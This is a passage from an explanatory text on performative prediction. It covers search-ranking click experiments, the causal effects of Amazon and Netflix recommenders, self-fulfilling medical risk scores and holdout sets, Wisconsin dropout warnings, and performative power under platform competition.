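Adding ads and boxes therefore reduced the first result's clicks about as much as moving it down one place did across all Google searches. Doing both reduced them more than either did alone. In the table, the first result kept 56% of its clicks when the ads and box were shown rather than hidden, and 34% when it was also one place lower. On these searches, the drop by itself therefore removed about 39% of the remaining clicks. That is close to the 44% for all Google searches, and it agrees with another comparison in the paper, where swapping results removed a similar percentage of clicks with or without ads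 and boxes.

The 66% figure is much less certain than the 44% for a simple swap. The researchers give the combined fall as 25 points, which implies the first result went from about 38% of clicks to 13%. Only about 1,500 clicks came from searches with a shopping box. If the seven groups were equal in size, each had about 210 of those clicks, and the 25-point fall would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way.

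For the simple swap, each group would have about 6,500 clicks and the margin would be under 2 points. But both margins are valid only if the clicks are independent. The 85 participants averaged more than 500 retained clicks each, and one person's clicks tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The participants were also not a random sample of people who search the web. The researchers recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, and told them the purpose of the study. Powermeter assigned arrangements at random, so the comparison is fair for these 85 people, but the size of the effect may differ for others. The European Commission's decision reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which is some evidence that the result is not peculiar to this group. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the qualitative finding to hold more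 widely, but leave it to later work to show whether the exact figures do.

The effect also varied with the kind of search. It was larger when Google reported more candidate results, perhaps because the top results are then closer in relevance and people have less reason to look past the first. It also tended to be larger when a specialised element sat between the two swapped results. The researchers randomised neither feature, so they do not claim that either causes the difference.

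### Forecasting clicks on a ranked page

In every Powermeter arrangement, the top result received the most clicks on average, even when the extension put Google's second or third choice there. If a search engine had forecast that whatever it ranked first would be the most popular result, the forecast would have come true in each arrangement, because the ranking can itself make a click forecast correct.

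Given this finding, an engine that sorted its results by average clicks would keep the same result in first place. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the orders they tested as close to performatively stable, at least compared with other non-personalised orders. Training on raw clicks could make an engine's existing order look right.

Clicks also depended on the result itself, not only on its position. Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when moved there. And when the first and third results traded places, the second result gained clicks although it hadn't moved. If people read down the page, this suggests that fewer of them stopped at the new top result than at the old one. Google's ranking therefore partly reflected which results people prefer. A click forecast can succeed because position draws clicks or because the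 ranking matches people's preferences. The experiment supports both explanations, and it can separate them because it showed the same result in different positions.

How much of this would appear as a steering gain depends on the loss. Suppose an engine gives the same forecast for a result in every search, and its forecasts match Powermeter's averages. If it forecasts 24% for a result in second place, then moves that result to the top and forecasts 43%, both forecasts are right on average.

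- The old forecast's squared error on the old display is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182.
- The new forecast's squared error on the old display is 0.182 + 0.19² = 0.219.
- The new forecast's squared error on the new display is 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245.

The learning gain is −0.036 and the steering gain is −0.027, so the total loss rises by 0.063. The promotion moved 19 points of clicks and made the new forecast come true, which removed 0.036 of avoidable error. But it also brought the click rate closer to 50%, which added 0.063 of noise. If the same 19-point movement had taken a result from 60% to 79%, the steering gain would have been +0.110. Even a large movement in a click experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the steering gain is positive or negative.

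### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate a recommender system's effect, because many people would have found the recommended item without help. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The click count includes that visit, but someone who wants winter clothing might have searched for a hat anyway.

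One study examined the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a toolbar. Over nine months from September 2013, they made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products, and about 30% of the visits came from clicks on recommendations. To find out how many of those clicks the recommendations caused, the researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while interest in the products recommended beside them stayed steady.

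A jump in visits to one product can be used to measure the effect of its recommendations only if interest in the recommended products stays steady. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, many people visited its page, and some clicked through to his older books. But the show may have made people curious about all his work, in which case some would have looked up the older books anyway.

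Sharma and colleagues counted a jump only if a product's traffic on one day was at least five times its median, five times the previous day's traffic and five times the past week's average. They found 4,774 such jumps. After discarding those where direct visits to a recommended product, through search or browsing, had varied by more than 30% of the size of the jump, they had 4,314.

Dividing the extra clicks by the extra visits gives the rate at which recommendations cause clicks, about 3%. Suppose, using invented figures that match the overall estimates, that a product normally gets 1,000 visits and 120 clicks on its recommendations, and a jump in traffic adds 10,000 visits and 300 clicks. At 3%, recommendations caused at most 30 of the usual 120 clicks. The other 90 came from people who would have reached those products anyway. By this reasoning, Sharma and colleagues estimate that recommendations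 caused about a quarter of the clicks on them, and that at least 75% would have happened without them.

They call their estimate of a quarter an upper bound because the calculation assumes that none of the usual visitors was already heading for the recommended product. Shoppers would also probably search harder if Amazon removed all its recommendations. However, the method could make the estimate too low, because requiring steady interest tends to select products with less interesting recommendations, and people who arrive during a jump may be less inclined to browse than ordinary visitors. The sample also contained unusually popular products and too many e-books. The "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations were the same for every visitor, so the estimate may not apply to personalised recommendations.

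If a quarter of recommendation clicks are caused in this way, recommendations account for about 8% of visits to Amazon's products, which is plausible. Sharma and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Belluf and colleagues (2012), which randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to see recommendations or not. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

Together, these results show that recommenders can predict behaviour successfully with little steering. If a recommender predicts that a shopper will look at a hat, and she would have looked at it anyway, the prediction is correct because the recommender identified an interest she already had. Click counts alone would not distinguish her from a shopper who became interested because of the recommendation.

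### Selection, exposure and targeting at Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* splits this success into more parts. The researchers fitted a model of choice to the viewing of about 2 million Netflix users in the United States over 35 days in early 2025. The model estimates each user's taste for each of about 7,000 titles from what the user watched before. In the model, recommending a title adds to its appeal by an amount that depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage.

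For any title, they compare two groups: average users who don't get the recommendation, and the users to whom Netflix chose to recommend it. Let a₀ and a₁ be the average user's chance of watching without and with the recommendation, and let t₀ and t₁ be the same chances for the chosen users. Then

t₁ − a₀ = (t₀ − a₀) + (a₁ − a₀) + [(t₁ − t₀) − (a₁ − a₀)].

The first term is selection, the part of the gap that exists because the chosen users were already more likely to watch. The second is exposure, the effect of recommending the title to anyone. The bracketed part is targeting, the extra effect of the recommendation on the chosen users. Averaged over titles, with more weight on those Netflix recommends often, selection accounts for 51.3% of the gap, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%.

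In the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance of watching it. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000, the percentages imply that about 16 in 1,000 of the chosen users would watch without the recommendation and about 30 in 1,000 watch with it. A little over half of their viewing would therefore have happened anyway, and the recommendation causes the rest. This causal share is about twice what Sharma and colleagues estimated for Amazon, although the two studies differ in products, method and kind of recommendation.

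Selection resembles learning, because the recommender has identified people who already want to watch. Exposure changes what people watch without any skill at prediction. Targeting requires the recommender both to find the right people and to change what they do, like the joint effect of a new model and a new population in the platform example. However, these three shares divide up a difference in viewing rather than a fall in loss.

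The targeting figure depends heavily on the model, which gives a title in a given place the same bonus for every user. The bonus multiplies everyone's odds of watching by roughly the same factor, so the chance of watching rises most for people who were already fairly likely to watch. If the odds triple, a chance of 0.1% rises by 0.2 points and a chance of 1.6% rises by 3 points, even though the second user is no more open to suggestion. The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't capture differences in how individual users respond to recommendations.

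In an experiment that made some categories of titles more prominent, the model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured switches. This is good evidence that the model describes how viewing moves between titles, but it doesn't directly test whether chosen users respond more than others.

The researchers also used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. They measured engagement as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day.

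| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would lower engagement by only 16%, so most users would still find something to watch. The effect on which titles they watch can be much larger. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce engagement less than random recommendations would, but it would concentrate viewing on far fewer titles, as measured by the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. About ten years earlier, Netflix used a version of matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from which people watched which titles.

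The researchers think the engagement figures are probably underestimates, because users would trust recommendations less if they became worse, and the model holds trust fixed. All the figures come from people who worked for or were paid by Netflix, using its data. Netflix has a commercial interest in its recommender's value, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### A frozen recommender beside an evolving one

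An experiment from the same company does not need a model of choice. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender in use when the test began, and the treatment group got each update as Netflix released it.

The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%. Users played 1.2% more distinct titles. The share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations, rather than from search or a title they had already started, rose by 0.5%. Recommendations moved from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, and their concentration fell by 5.7%. The concentration of plays fell by only 1.2%, so what people watched changed much less than what Netflix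 recommended.

These effects are small because the test measures two months of improvements to an already mature system. Aridor and colleagues calculate that the 0.21% effect is about 5% as large as the 4% loss of engagement estimated for a return to matrix factorisation.

The results don't show how much better the new recommender predicts. Mean reciprocal rank, a common test of recommendation quality, rose by 0.1%. It is higher when the title a user plays was in a higher row on the homepage. Better forecasts of what users want would raise it, but it would also rise if users became more willing to play whatever was in the top rows. Powermeter found that position alone can move many clicks, so a live measure of this kind mixes accuracy with the effect of the display.

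The evidence on satisfaction is also mixed. Users in the treatment group finished or watched at least 30 minutes of 1.3% more titles, and they gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But slightly smaller shares of their plays reached 30 minutes or received a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the new recommender led people to try extra titles that interested them less than their first choices. After adjusting for this, they could not tell whether the titles users switched to suited them better or worse than the ones they replaced.

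Netflix could have measured both the accuracy gain and the steering gain with these two groups if it had also stored the updated system's forecasts for the control group and compared them with what those users watched.

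## What does accuracy mean for a risk score that people act on?

Netflix's software acts on its own forecasts, but a hospital's risk score changes nothing until a doctor sees it and decides how to treat the patient. A school's dropout warning likewise depends on a counsellor or teacher. These people usually want to prevent the death or dropout, so a forecast that proves correct may mean that they failed.

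Suppose two hospitals start using a score for the risk of dying within a year (all figures invented). In each, the score gives half the patients a 60% risk and flags them, and gives the other half a 20% risk. Both forecasts match the death rates before deployment. In the treating hospital, doctors start giving flagged patients a drug that nobody got before, which halves their risk. In the withholding hospital, everyone used to get a burdensome treatment. Doctors there stop giving it to flagged patients because they seem too ill to benefit, even though it was keeping some of them alive.

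| | Deaths per 100 flagged patients | Deaths per 100 other patients | AUC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals before the score | 60 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Treating hospital after | 30 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Withholding hospital after | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a medical score separates patients. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks patients no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

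In the treating hospital, 30 fewer people die in every 200, yet both measures get worse and the steering gain is −0.03. In the withholding hospital, 20 more people die, both measures improve, and the steering gain is +0.02.

Squared error and AUC don't always agree. If a forecast is q and patients die at rate p, the expected squared error is q² + p(1 − 2q), so saving lives raises the error only when the forecast was above 50%. If treatment cut the risk of patients flagged at 40% to 15%, their squared error would fall from 0.24 to 0.19, but the AUC would still drop. Many events that doctors forecast have rates below 50%, so an effective treatment can produce a positive steering gain in squared error while lowering the AUC.

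### When a harmful score keeps its accuracy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out when a score can hurt patients without its AUC falling. The paper calls a score self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old practice.

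Their setting is deliberately simple. One yes-or-no feature splits patients into two groups. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome can be good, such as surviving a year, or bad, such as a heart attack.

Suppose treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the group with the higher forecast, the outcome becomes more common in that group. If they used to treat everybody and now stop treating the group with the lower forecast, the outcome becomes rarer in that group. Either way, the groups move further apart and the AUC rises. When the outcome is survival and doctors used to treat everybody, the rise in AUC comes from extra deaths. This can happen however accurate the score was on old data, so a good validation study doesn't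 protect patients.

Their main example is hypothetical but uses realistic medical assumptions. A cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so these are the patients who would have benefited. Without it, they die even sooner, and the model separates the groups better than before. Doctors use some real scores to limit treatment this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to prevent over-treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

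Within this setting, the change in AUC does show whether patients gained or lost, provided that the analyst knows what doctors did before.

| Who gets treatment under the score | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
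| Patients with the best outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The treating hospital belongs in the top row and the withholding hospital in the bottom one. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful scores whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such scores could arise without large differences in how patients responded to treatment.

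Most hospitals can't use the table directly, because their doctors were already treating some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave this case, and scores with many features, to later work. They recommend randomly choosing which caregivers see the score, then comparing patients' outcomes between the two groups instead of measuring the score's accuracy.

Calibration, the match between forecasts and actual rates, is no safer as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, doctors treat patients as before or the treatment has no effect. In the hospital that gives the drug, a 60% forecast can stay correct only if the drug has no effect.

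This result covers a score that also matched the old data. A score that doctors have retrained until it is performatively stable can be calibrated on current patients and still influence their care, but it may lead doctors to treat patients badly. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. A stable score might settle at 30%. Doctors would treat the patient mildly, the risk would stay at 30%, and the forecast would be right, although the patient might have been better off with full treatment.

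### Estimating outcomes with and without the score

Retraining shows why the untreated risk matters. Suppose the hospital prescribes the drug to anyone with a score above 50%, then retrains the score on its recent records. With the drug, 30% of flagged patients die, so the new score puts their risk at 30%. On current patients, this cuts the squared error from 0.23 to 0.185, a learning gain of 0.045. But no patient now scores above 50%, so doctors stop prescribing the drug and the death rate among these patients returns to 60%. The squared error after deployment is then 0.245, so the steering gain is −0.06.

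In the treating hospital, the deployment effect (the change from using no score) is −30 deaths per 200 patients, and the retraining effect (the change from the previous version) is +30. Boeken and colleagues simulate a similar case and estimate a deployment effect of −0.47 and a retraining effect of +0.47. Their printed formula would give a fall of only about 0.28, so the simulation probably used a steeper risk curve.

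Boeken and colleagues prove that records of features and outcomes from only one situation, with the score or without it, can't determine the average outcome in the other. The platform had this problem with its year of logs. But a hospital can often record the treatment, which lies between the score and the outcome. If the score affects patients only through treatment, and the records contain everything else that influenced both treatment and outcome, then patients with the same features and treatment have the same expected outcome whether or not the score was in use. They call the recorded variables a domain pivot.

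The analyst then needs outcomes from only one situation, but treatments from both. Suppose that before deployment, doctors at a third hospital gave the drug to 20% of high-risk patients. Of the treated patients, 30% died, compared with 60% of the untreated, for an overall death rate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%. The hospital shows doctors the score and asks what they would prescribe, while colleagues who haven't seen it decide the actual treatment. If the doctors say they would treat 90%, the predicted death rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%. The estimated deployment effect for these patients is −21 percentage points, and the hospital obtained it before the score influenced anyone's care.

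By the same figures, a forecast of 54% has a squared error of 0.248 on the old patients and would have one of 0.265 on the new patients, so the steering gain is about −0.017.

After deployment, the hospital can estimate what each patient's risk would be without the score. Doctors record how they intend to treat a patient, then see the score and make their final decision. The hospital combines the recorded intentions, which show how doctors would have treated patients without the score, with the outcomes observed under it. Boeken and colleagues call the resulting estimate the baseline predictor, and it is the right target for retraining a warning system.

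Boeken and colleagues do this with two regressions. The first predicts the outcome from the features and the pivot in the situation where outcomes are available. The second averages those predictions over the treatments chosen in the other situation.

The method fails if doctors gave the drug mainly to fitter patients and the records don't show who was fit, because the 30% death rate would then partly reflect who got the drug. The method can't use the treating hospital's old records, because nobody there had received the drug and the records therefore don't show how treated patients fared. Doctors also may not prescribe what they say they would. A hospital can't check the main assumption before deploying the score, because it has no outcomes under the score yet.

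### Monitoring a score that doctors follow

A hospital also has to check whether a score has become unreliable since deployment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A doctor sees the prediction, then books a follow-up appointment within five days or sends the patient home without one.

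They define accuracy separately for each of these options. For example, the positive predictive value without an appointment is the share of patients predicted to return without one who really would. Calculating it only from patients who went home without an appointment biases the estimate. Suppose the model predicts that 100 patients will return if they get no appointment, and 60 of them would. Doctors book appointments for the 70 who worry them most, including 48 of those 60. Of the 30 who go home without one, 12 return. The observed predictive value is 40%, although the true value is 60%. If the hospital had set an alarm for values below 50%, it would go off even though nothing was wrong with the model.

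The negative predictive value, the share of patients predicted to stay away who actually do, is biased upwards, probably because the patients who get no appointment are those whom doctors also judged safe. A real decline in the model's performance could therefore go unnoticed.

Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for an alarm:

- The average predictive values fall below set thresholds. This is the easiest criterion to interpret, but the averages can stay level while the model gets worse for some groups of patients.
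- The predictive values fall below thresholds for particular groups, such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. This is more sensitive but requires more data before launch to set the thresholds, and the hospital has to allow for running many tests at once.
- The predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks, by more than a set tolerance, for any kind of patient. This is the most sensitive criterion, but it can raise an alarm over a tiny group, or over a model that was never well calibrated to begin with.

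We can test each criterion on observational data, where doctors decide who gets an appointment, or on interventional data, where the hospital assigns appointments at random.

With observational data, the analyst has to correct for doctors' choices, for instance by giving more weight to patients who got an option that was unlikely for them. This requires a record of the reasons for those choices and some patients of each kind who got each option. If doctors book an appointment for everyone with a high score, the records can't show what would have happened to those patients without an appointment. The score therefore becomes harder to check from ordinary records as doctors follow it more closely.

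Randomising who gets an appointment removes the effect of doctors' choices, but some patients whom the model expects to return would go home without an appointment. Feng and colleagues list other problems that randomising does not solve. Doctors may run the model only for difficult cases, or an emergency department may be more likely to admit someone because the model flagged that person earlier. In the second case, the flag changes the outcome label without changing the patient's health, and randomising appointments would not reveal this.

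### Patients who get no score

In medicine, a holdout set is a group of patients whose doctors don't receive the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose it mainly as a source of training data that the score hasn't influenced. Doctors can give these patients any treatment, deciding as they ordinarily would. The hospital uses their records to estimate risk under standard care, and retrains the score only on those records.

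Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set, because doctors had a reason to leave them untreated. If the treating hospital withheld the score from a random holdout set, 60% of the high-risk patients in it would still die, so a model retrained on that set would still forecast 60%.

A hospital can also measure the steering gain by scoring the held-out patients, as a platform would with its holdout users. If it calculates those scores only after the outcomes are known, no doctor has to hide a risk from a patient.

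The size of the set involves a trade-off. Held-out patients miss the benefit of the score, while a set that is too small produces a poor score for everyone else. With N patients in total and n in the holdout, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the expected cost per patient without a score and k₂(n) is the expected cost per patient with a score trained on n people. The best size is where one more held-out patient costs as much as the improved score saves among all the others. If going without the score raises a patient's chance of the disease by half a percentage point, adding a patient is worthwhile while the improvement prevents more than 0.005 expected cases in everyone else.

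They apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year, and a score that the health service refits every five years, they estimate the best set size as 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies, or about 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A more flexible method gives 13,313, but the expected number of cases over five years is almost the same, 8,164 instead of 8,172, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise choosing a set that is too large rather than too small.

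These figures come from synthetic data that resemble the original records. The printed formula also multiplies treated women's risk by 0.37, although aspirin reduces it only to about 63% of its untreated level. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how the method works than for deciding how many women a real service should hold out.

More generally, they measure the total loss from inaccuracy relative to a score that gives every patient's true risk. Without a holdout set, that loss grows at least in proportion to the population N, whether the hospital never updates the score or retrains it on patients the score has influenced. With the best holdout size and updating schedule, it grows only as N to the power 2/3, so the loss per patient halves when the population grows eightfold. These results assume that the true risks drift over time and that the score's benefit depends on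 how closely it matches them.

The ethical objection to a holdout set is that a doctor owes each patient the best available care, which includes a useful score. Patients in the holdout set give up that benefit for the sake of later patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, reply that without such a set the score eventually becomes inaccurate for everybody. High-risk patients whose scores are too low may then miss treatment they need. Held-out patients still have access to every treatment and to their doctor's judgement.

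This reply is strongest when withholding the score does little harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections, where ordinary practice already finds most cases. Chislett and colleagues accept that a holdout set may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if going without intervention could seriously harm patients. The case for a holdout set also weakens if a hospital records treatments well enough to use Boeken and colleagues' method. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that many hospitals do, because it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a complicated decision.

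The objection to withholding scores from some patients depends on how those patients are chosen. A simple random sample is best for training, but patients don't consent to being in it. Asking for volunteers respects their choice but produces an unrepresentative sample, and a score trained on it may be worse for groups that rarely volunteer. Withholding scores across whole hospitals or districts lets doctors treat all their patients alike, but care then depends on where a patient lives. In the United Kingdom, a hospital generally doesn't need consent to use a prediction model in someone's care or to train one on health records. Chislett and colleagues think that withholding a score may still ethically require consent, because it isn't done for that patient's benefit.

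### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether each middle-school pupil would finish high school on time. The system used more than 40 features and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but did not require it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils.

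The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But the scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, as one would expect if warnings led schools to help.

The system added and subtracted a margin of error, almost always about 0.03, to get a range around each pupil's predicted chance of graduating. It labelled pupils high-risk if the whole range was below the department's threshold of 0.785, low-risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity at each cutoff between labels to estimate the effect of the label.

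| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimates are imprecise because the comparison uses only pupils within 0.01 of a cutoff, and they don't show how the label affected pupils far below the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, so the uncertainty isn't explained by districts failing to open the scores.

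The label's effect also seems too small to explain the miscalibration. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, the average score was about 0.35 for White pupils and 0.6 for other pupils. An effect of 5 points would account for little of the gap between either score and the graduation rate, unless the label helped pupils with very low scores much more than those near the cutoff. Because White pupils scored lower at the same graduation rate, a school that started with the lowest scores would reach them before equally at-risk pupils of other backgrounds.

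Even if the label helped pupils graduate, it would not be a self-defeating forecast as measured by squared error. At the cutoff for high risk, the predicted chance of graduating is about 75.5%. Because the prediction already treats graduating as more likely than not, raising actual graduation by 4.8 percentage points would reduce squared error by 0.048 × 0.51, or about 0.024. The interval for the label's effect implies a steering gain between −0.010 and +0.059 for these pupils.

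According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help flagged pupils then received. Without that data, an analyst can't use the help as a domain pivot, or tell whether schools did little or gave help that didn't work. Randomised trials of other warning systems have been no more encouraging about final results. One trial by the US Department of Education, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on its other measures.

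Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual risk scores. Once a model included features of a pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and social make-up, adding the pupil's own test scores and absences improved the predictions only slightly. They argue that targeting help by school and district alone would have raised graduation by at least as much as using the individual risk scores, for any effect within the range they estimated. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

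## What does performative power tell a regulator about competition and harm?

A video creator who dislikes one platform's rules can often move to another, unlike a pupil in Wisconsin, who could not choose a rival warning system. Being able to leave limits how far a platform can push people. Competition authorities try to measure such limits. Performative power, the largest average change a firm can cause in people's data, gives them a measure that doesn't depend on prices.

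Hardt and colleagues studied how competition affects performative power in a model called strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort changing their features to get a favourable decision. These changes don't affect their true outcomes, just as padding a video doesn't make its audience stay.

### What promotion is worth

Let γ be the value of a favourable decision and β the value of the best alternative outside the firm. The difference, Δγ = max(0, γ − β), is the surplus utility. A person with original features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise

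Δγ f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if not, and c is the cost of the change. People therefore change only if the cost is no more than the surplus, and only as far as the rule requires.

Suppose promotion is worth 5 minutes of padding to a creator. If a rival site offers something worth 3 minutes of padding, the surplus is 2, and nobody will pad by more than that. Hardt and colleagues prove that

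P ≤ 2LΔγ,

where L is the largest distance the analyst counts per unit of cost. Here both are in minutes, so L is 1, and the rival lowers the limit from 10 minutes to 4. The factor of 2 allows for people who have already moved as far as they will go in one direction. If the alternative is as good as promotion, the limit is zero even for a monopoly.

This result assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly rationally. It also assumes that people keep using the service whatever rule the firm picks, so a better alternative reduces their effort but doesn't make them leave.

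Full personalisation gives a firm as much performative power as people's willingness to change allows. The proof assumes that each person has an identifying feature that nobody can alter, and that the firm can use any rule. Restricting personalisation could therefore reduce a firm's power without adding a competitor.

### A stricter cutoff at the creators' expense

Hardt and colleagues also use the model to show how a firm can lower its loss by making participants worse off. For example, suppose again that channels' natural video lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 60 minutes, creators will pad by up to 5 minutes, and the platform wants to promote channels that will hold their audience. The chance that a channel holds its audience rises by one percentage point per minute, from 20% at 10 minutes to 70% at 60 (invented figures).

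| Cutoff | Channels promoted, by natural length | Channels that pad | Platform's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (supervised learning) | 35 minutes and over | 35 to 40 minutes | 37.5% |
| 45 minutes (ex-post optimum) | 40 minutes and over | 40 to 45 minutes | 37.0% |

On the data under the first cutoff, both rules have an error rate of 37.5%, so the learning gain is zero and the half-point improvement comes entirely from steering.

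Channels whose videos naturally run 35 to 40 minutes used to pad them by 2.5 minutes on average to get a promotion worth 5 minutes of padding, and now they get no promotion. Those whose videos run 40 to 45 minutes used to be promoted without padding, and now they pad by 2.5 minutes on average. Together these groups make up a fifth of all channels and lose the equivalent of 2.5 minutes on average, while no channel gains. A creator whose videos naturally run exactly 40 minutes must now pad by the full 5 minutes, which cancels out the value of the promotion.

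In general, the ex-post cutoff exceeds the supervised one by Δγ, so the burden grows with the surplus. In the earlier example with a rival site, the surplus is 2 and the cutoff rises only to 42.

The size of the increase also depends on how many creators are willing to pad. If half of them never pad, the best cutoff in this example is 42.5 minutes instead of 45. Channels that naturally run 40 to 42.5 minutes and don't pad then lose their promotion, although most of them would have held their audience.

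### Two platforms offering the same service

Hardt and colleagues then add a second platform. Each channel has a single numerical feature, and the chance that it holds its audience rises with that feature. Each platform promotes channels whose feature is above a cutoff. It gains a fixed amount from a promoted channel that holds its audience and loses the same amount on one that doesn't. Creators choose whichever platform leaves them better off, and choose at random if the cutoffs are equal.

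If both platforms used the 45-minute cutoff, either could lower its own slightly and win every creator. This undercutting stops when a lower cutoff would lose money, which in the example happens at 25 minutes. At that cutoff, both platforms promote channels that naturally run 20 minutes or more, and half of those channels hold their audience, so each platform breaks even.

At this point each platform's performative power is zero. A platform that raises its cutoff loses all its creators to the rival, where the cutoff is still 25, so no video changes length. A platform that lowers its cutoff would change some videos but lose money, and Hardt and colleagues count only rules that don't lose money. The result resembles Bertrand competition, where two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

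The finding of zero performative power depends on excluding rules that lose money. A platform that could afford losses might lower its cutoff from 25 minutes to 20, win every creator and change video lengths by 0.5 minutes on average. A monopoly could achieve the same average change by raising the cutoff from 25 minutes to 45. A regulator worried about a rich firm taking losses to enter a market would need to count loss-making rules among the firm's possible actions.

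Performative power is zero only if creators can also move freely between platforms. If leaving meant losing their subscribers, a platform could raise its cutoff somewhat without driving away every creator, so it would have some performative power. Even when performative power is zero, a tenth of channels pad their videos to reach the cutoff, the same share as under the monopoly's 45-minute rule.

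### Many platforms, and platforms that collude

Competition reduces performative power less when people don't choose the firm with the better terms. In what Hardt and colleagues call a mixture economy, each person picks one of C firms at random, all the firms have the same loss function, and outside conditions stay fixed. Each firm anticipates how people will respond to its own model. Because it reaches only 1/C of the people, its power is at most 1/C of a monopoly's.

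"Performative Power" proves that each firm's equilibrium loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on the current data by at most the firm's power multiplied by the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. As the number of firms grows, this gap disappears, and a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point. If the firms collude, their power adds up to a monopoly's, and they all choose the performatively optimal model.

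Applying this to the viewer example (μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25) gives an equilibrium model of θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/C).

| Number of platforms | Forecast for fans | Fans who watch | Each platform's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or any number colluding | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 82% | 78% | 0.173 |
| 10 | 77.6% | 76.9% | 0.178 |
| Very many | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |

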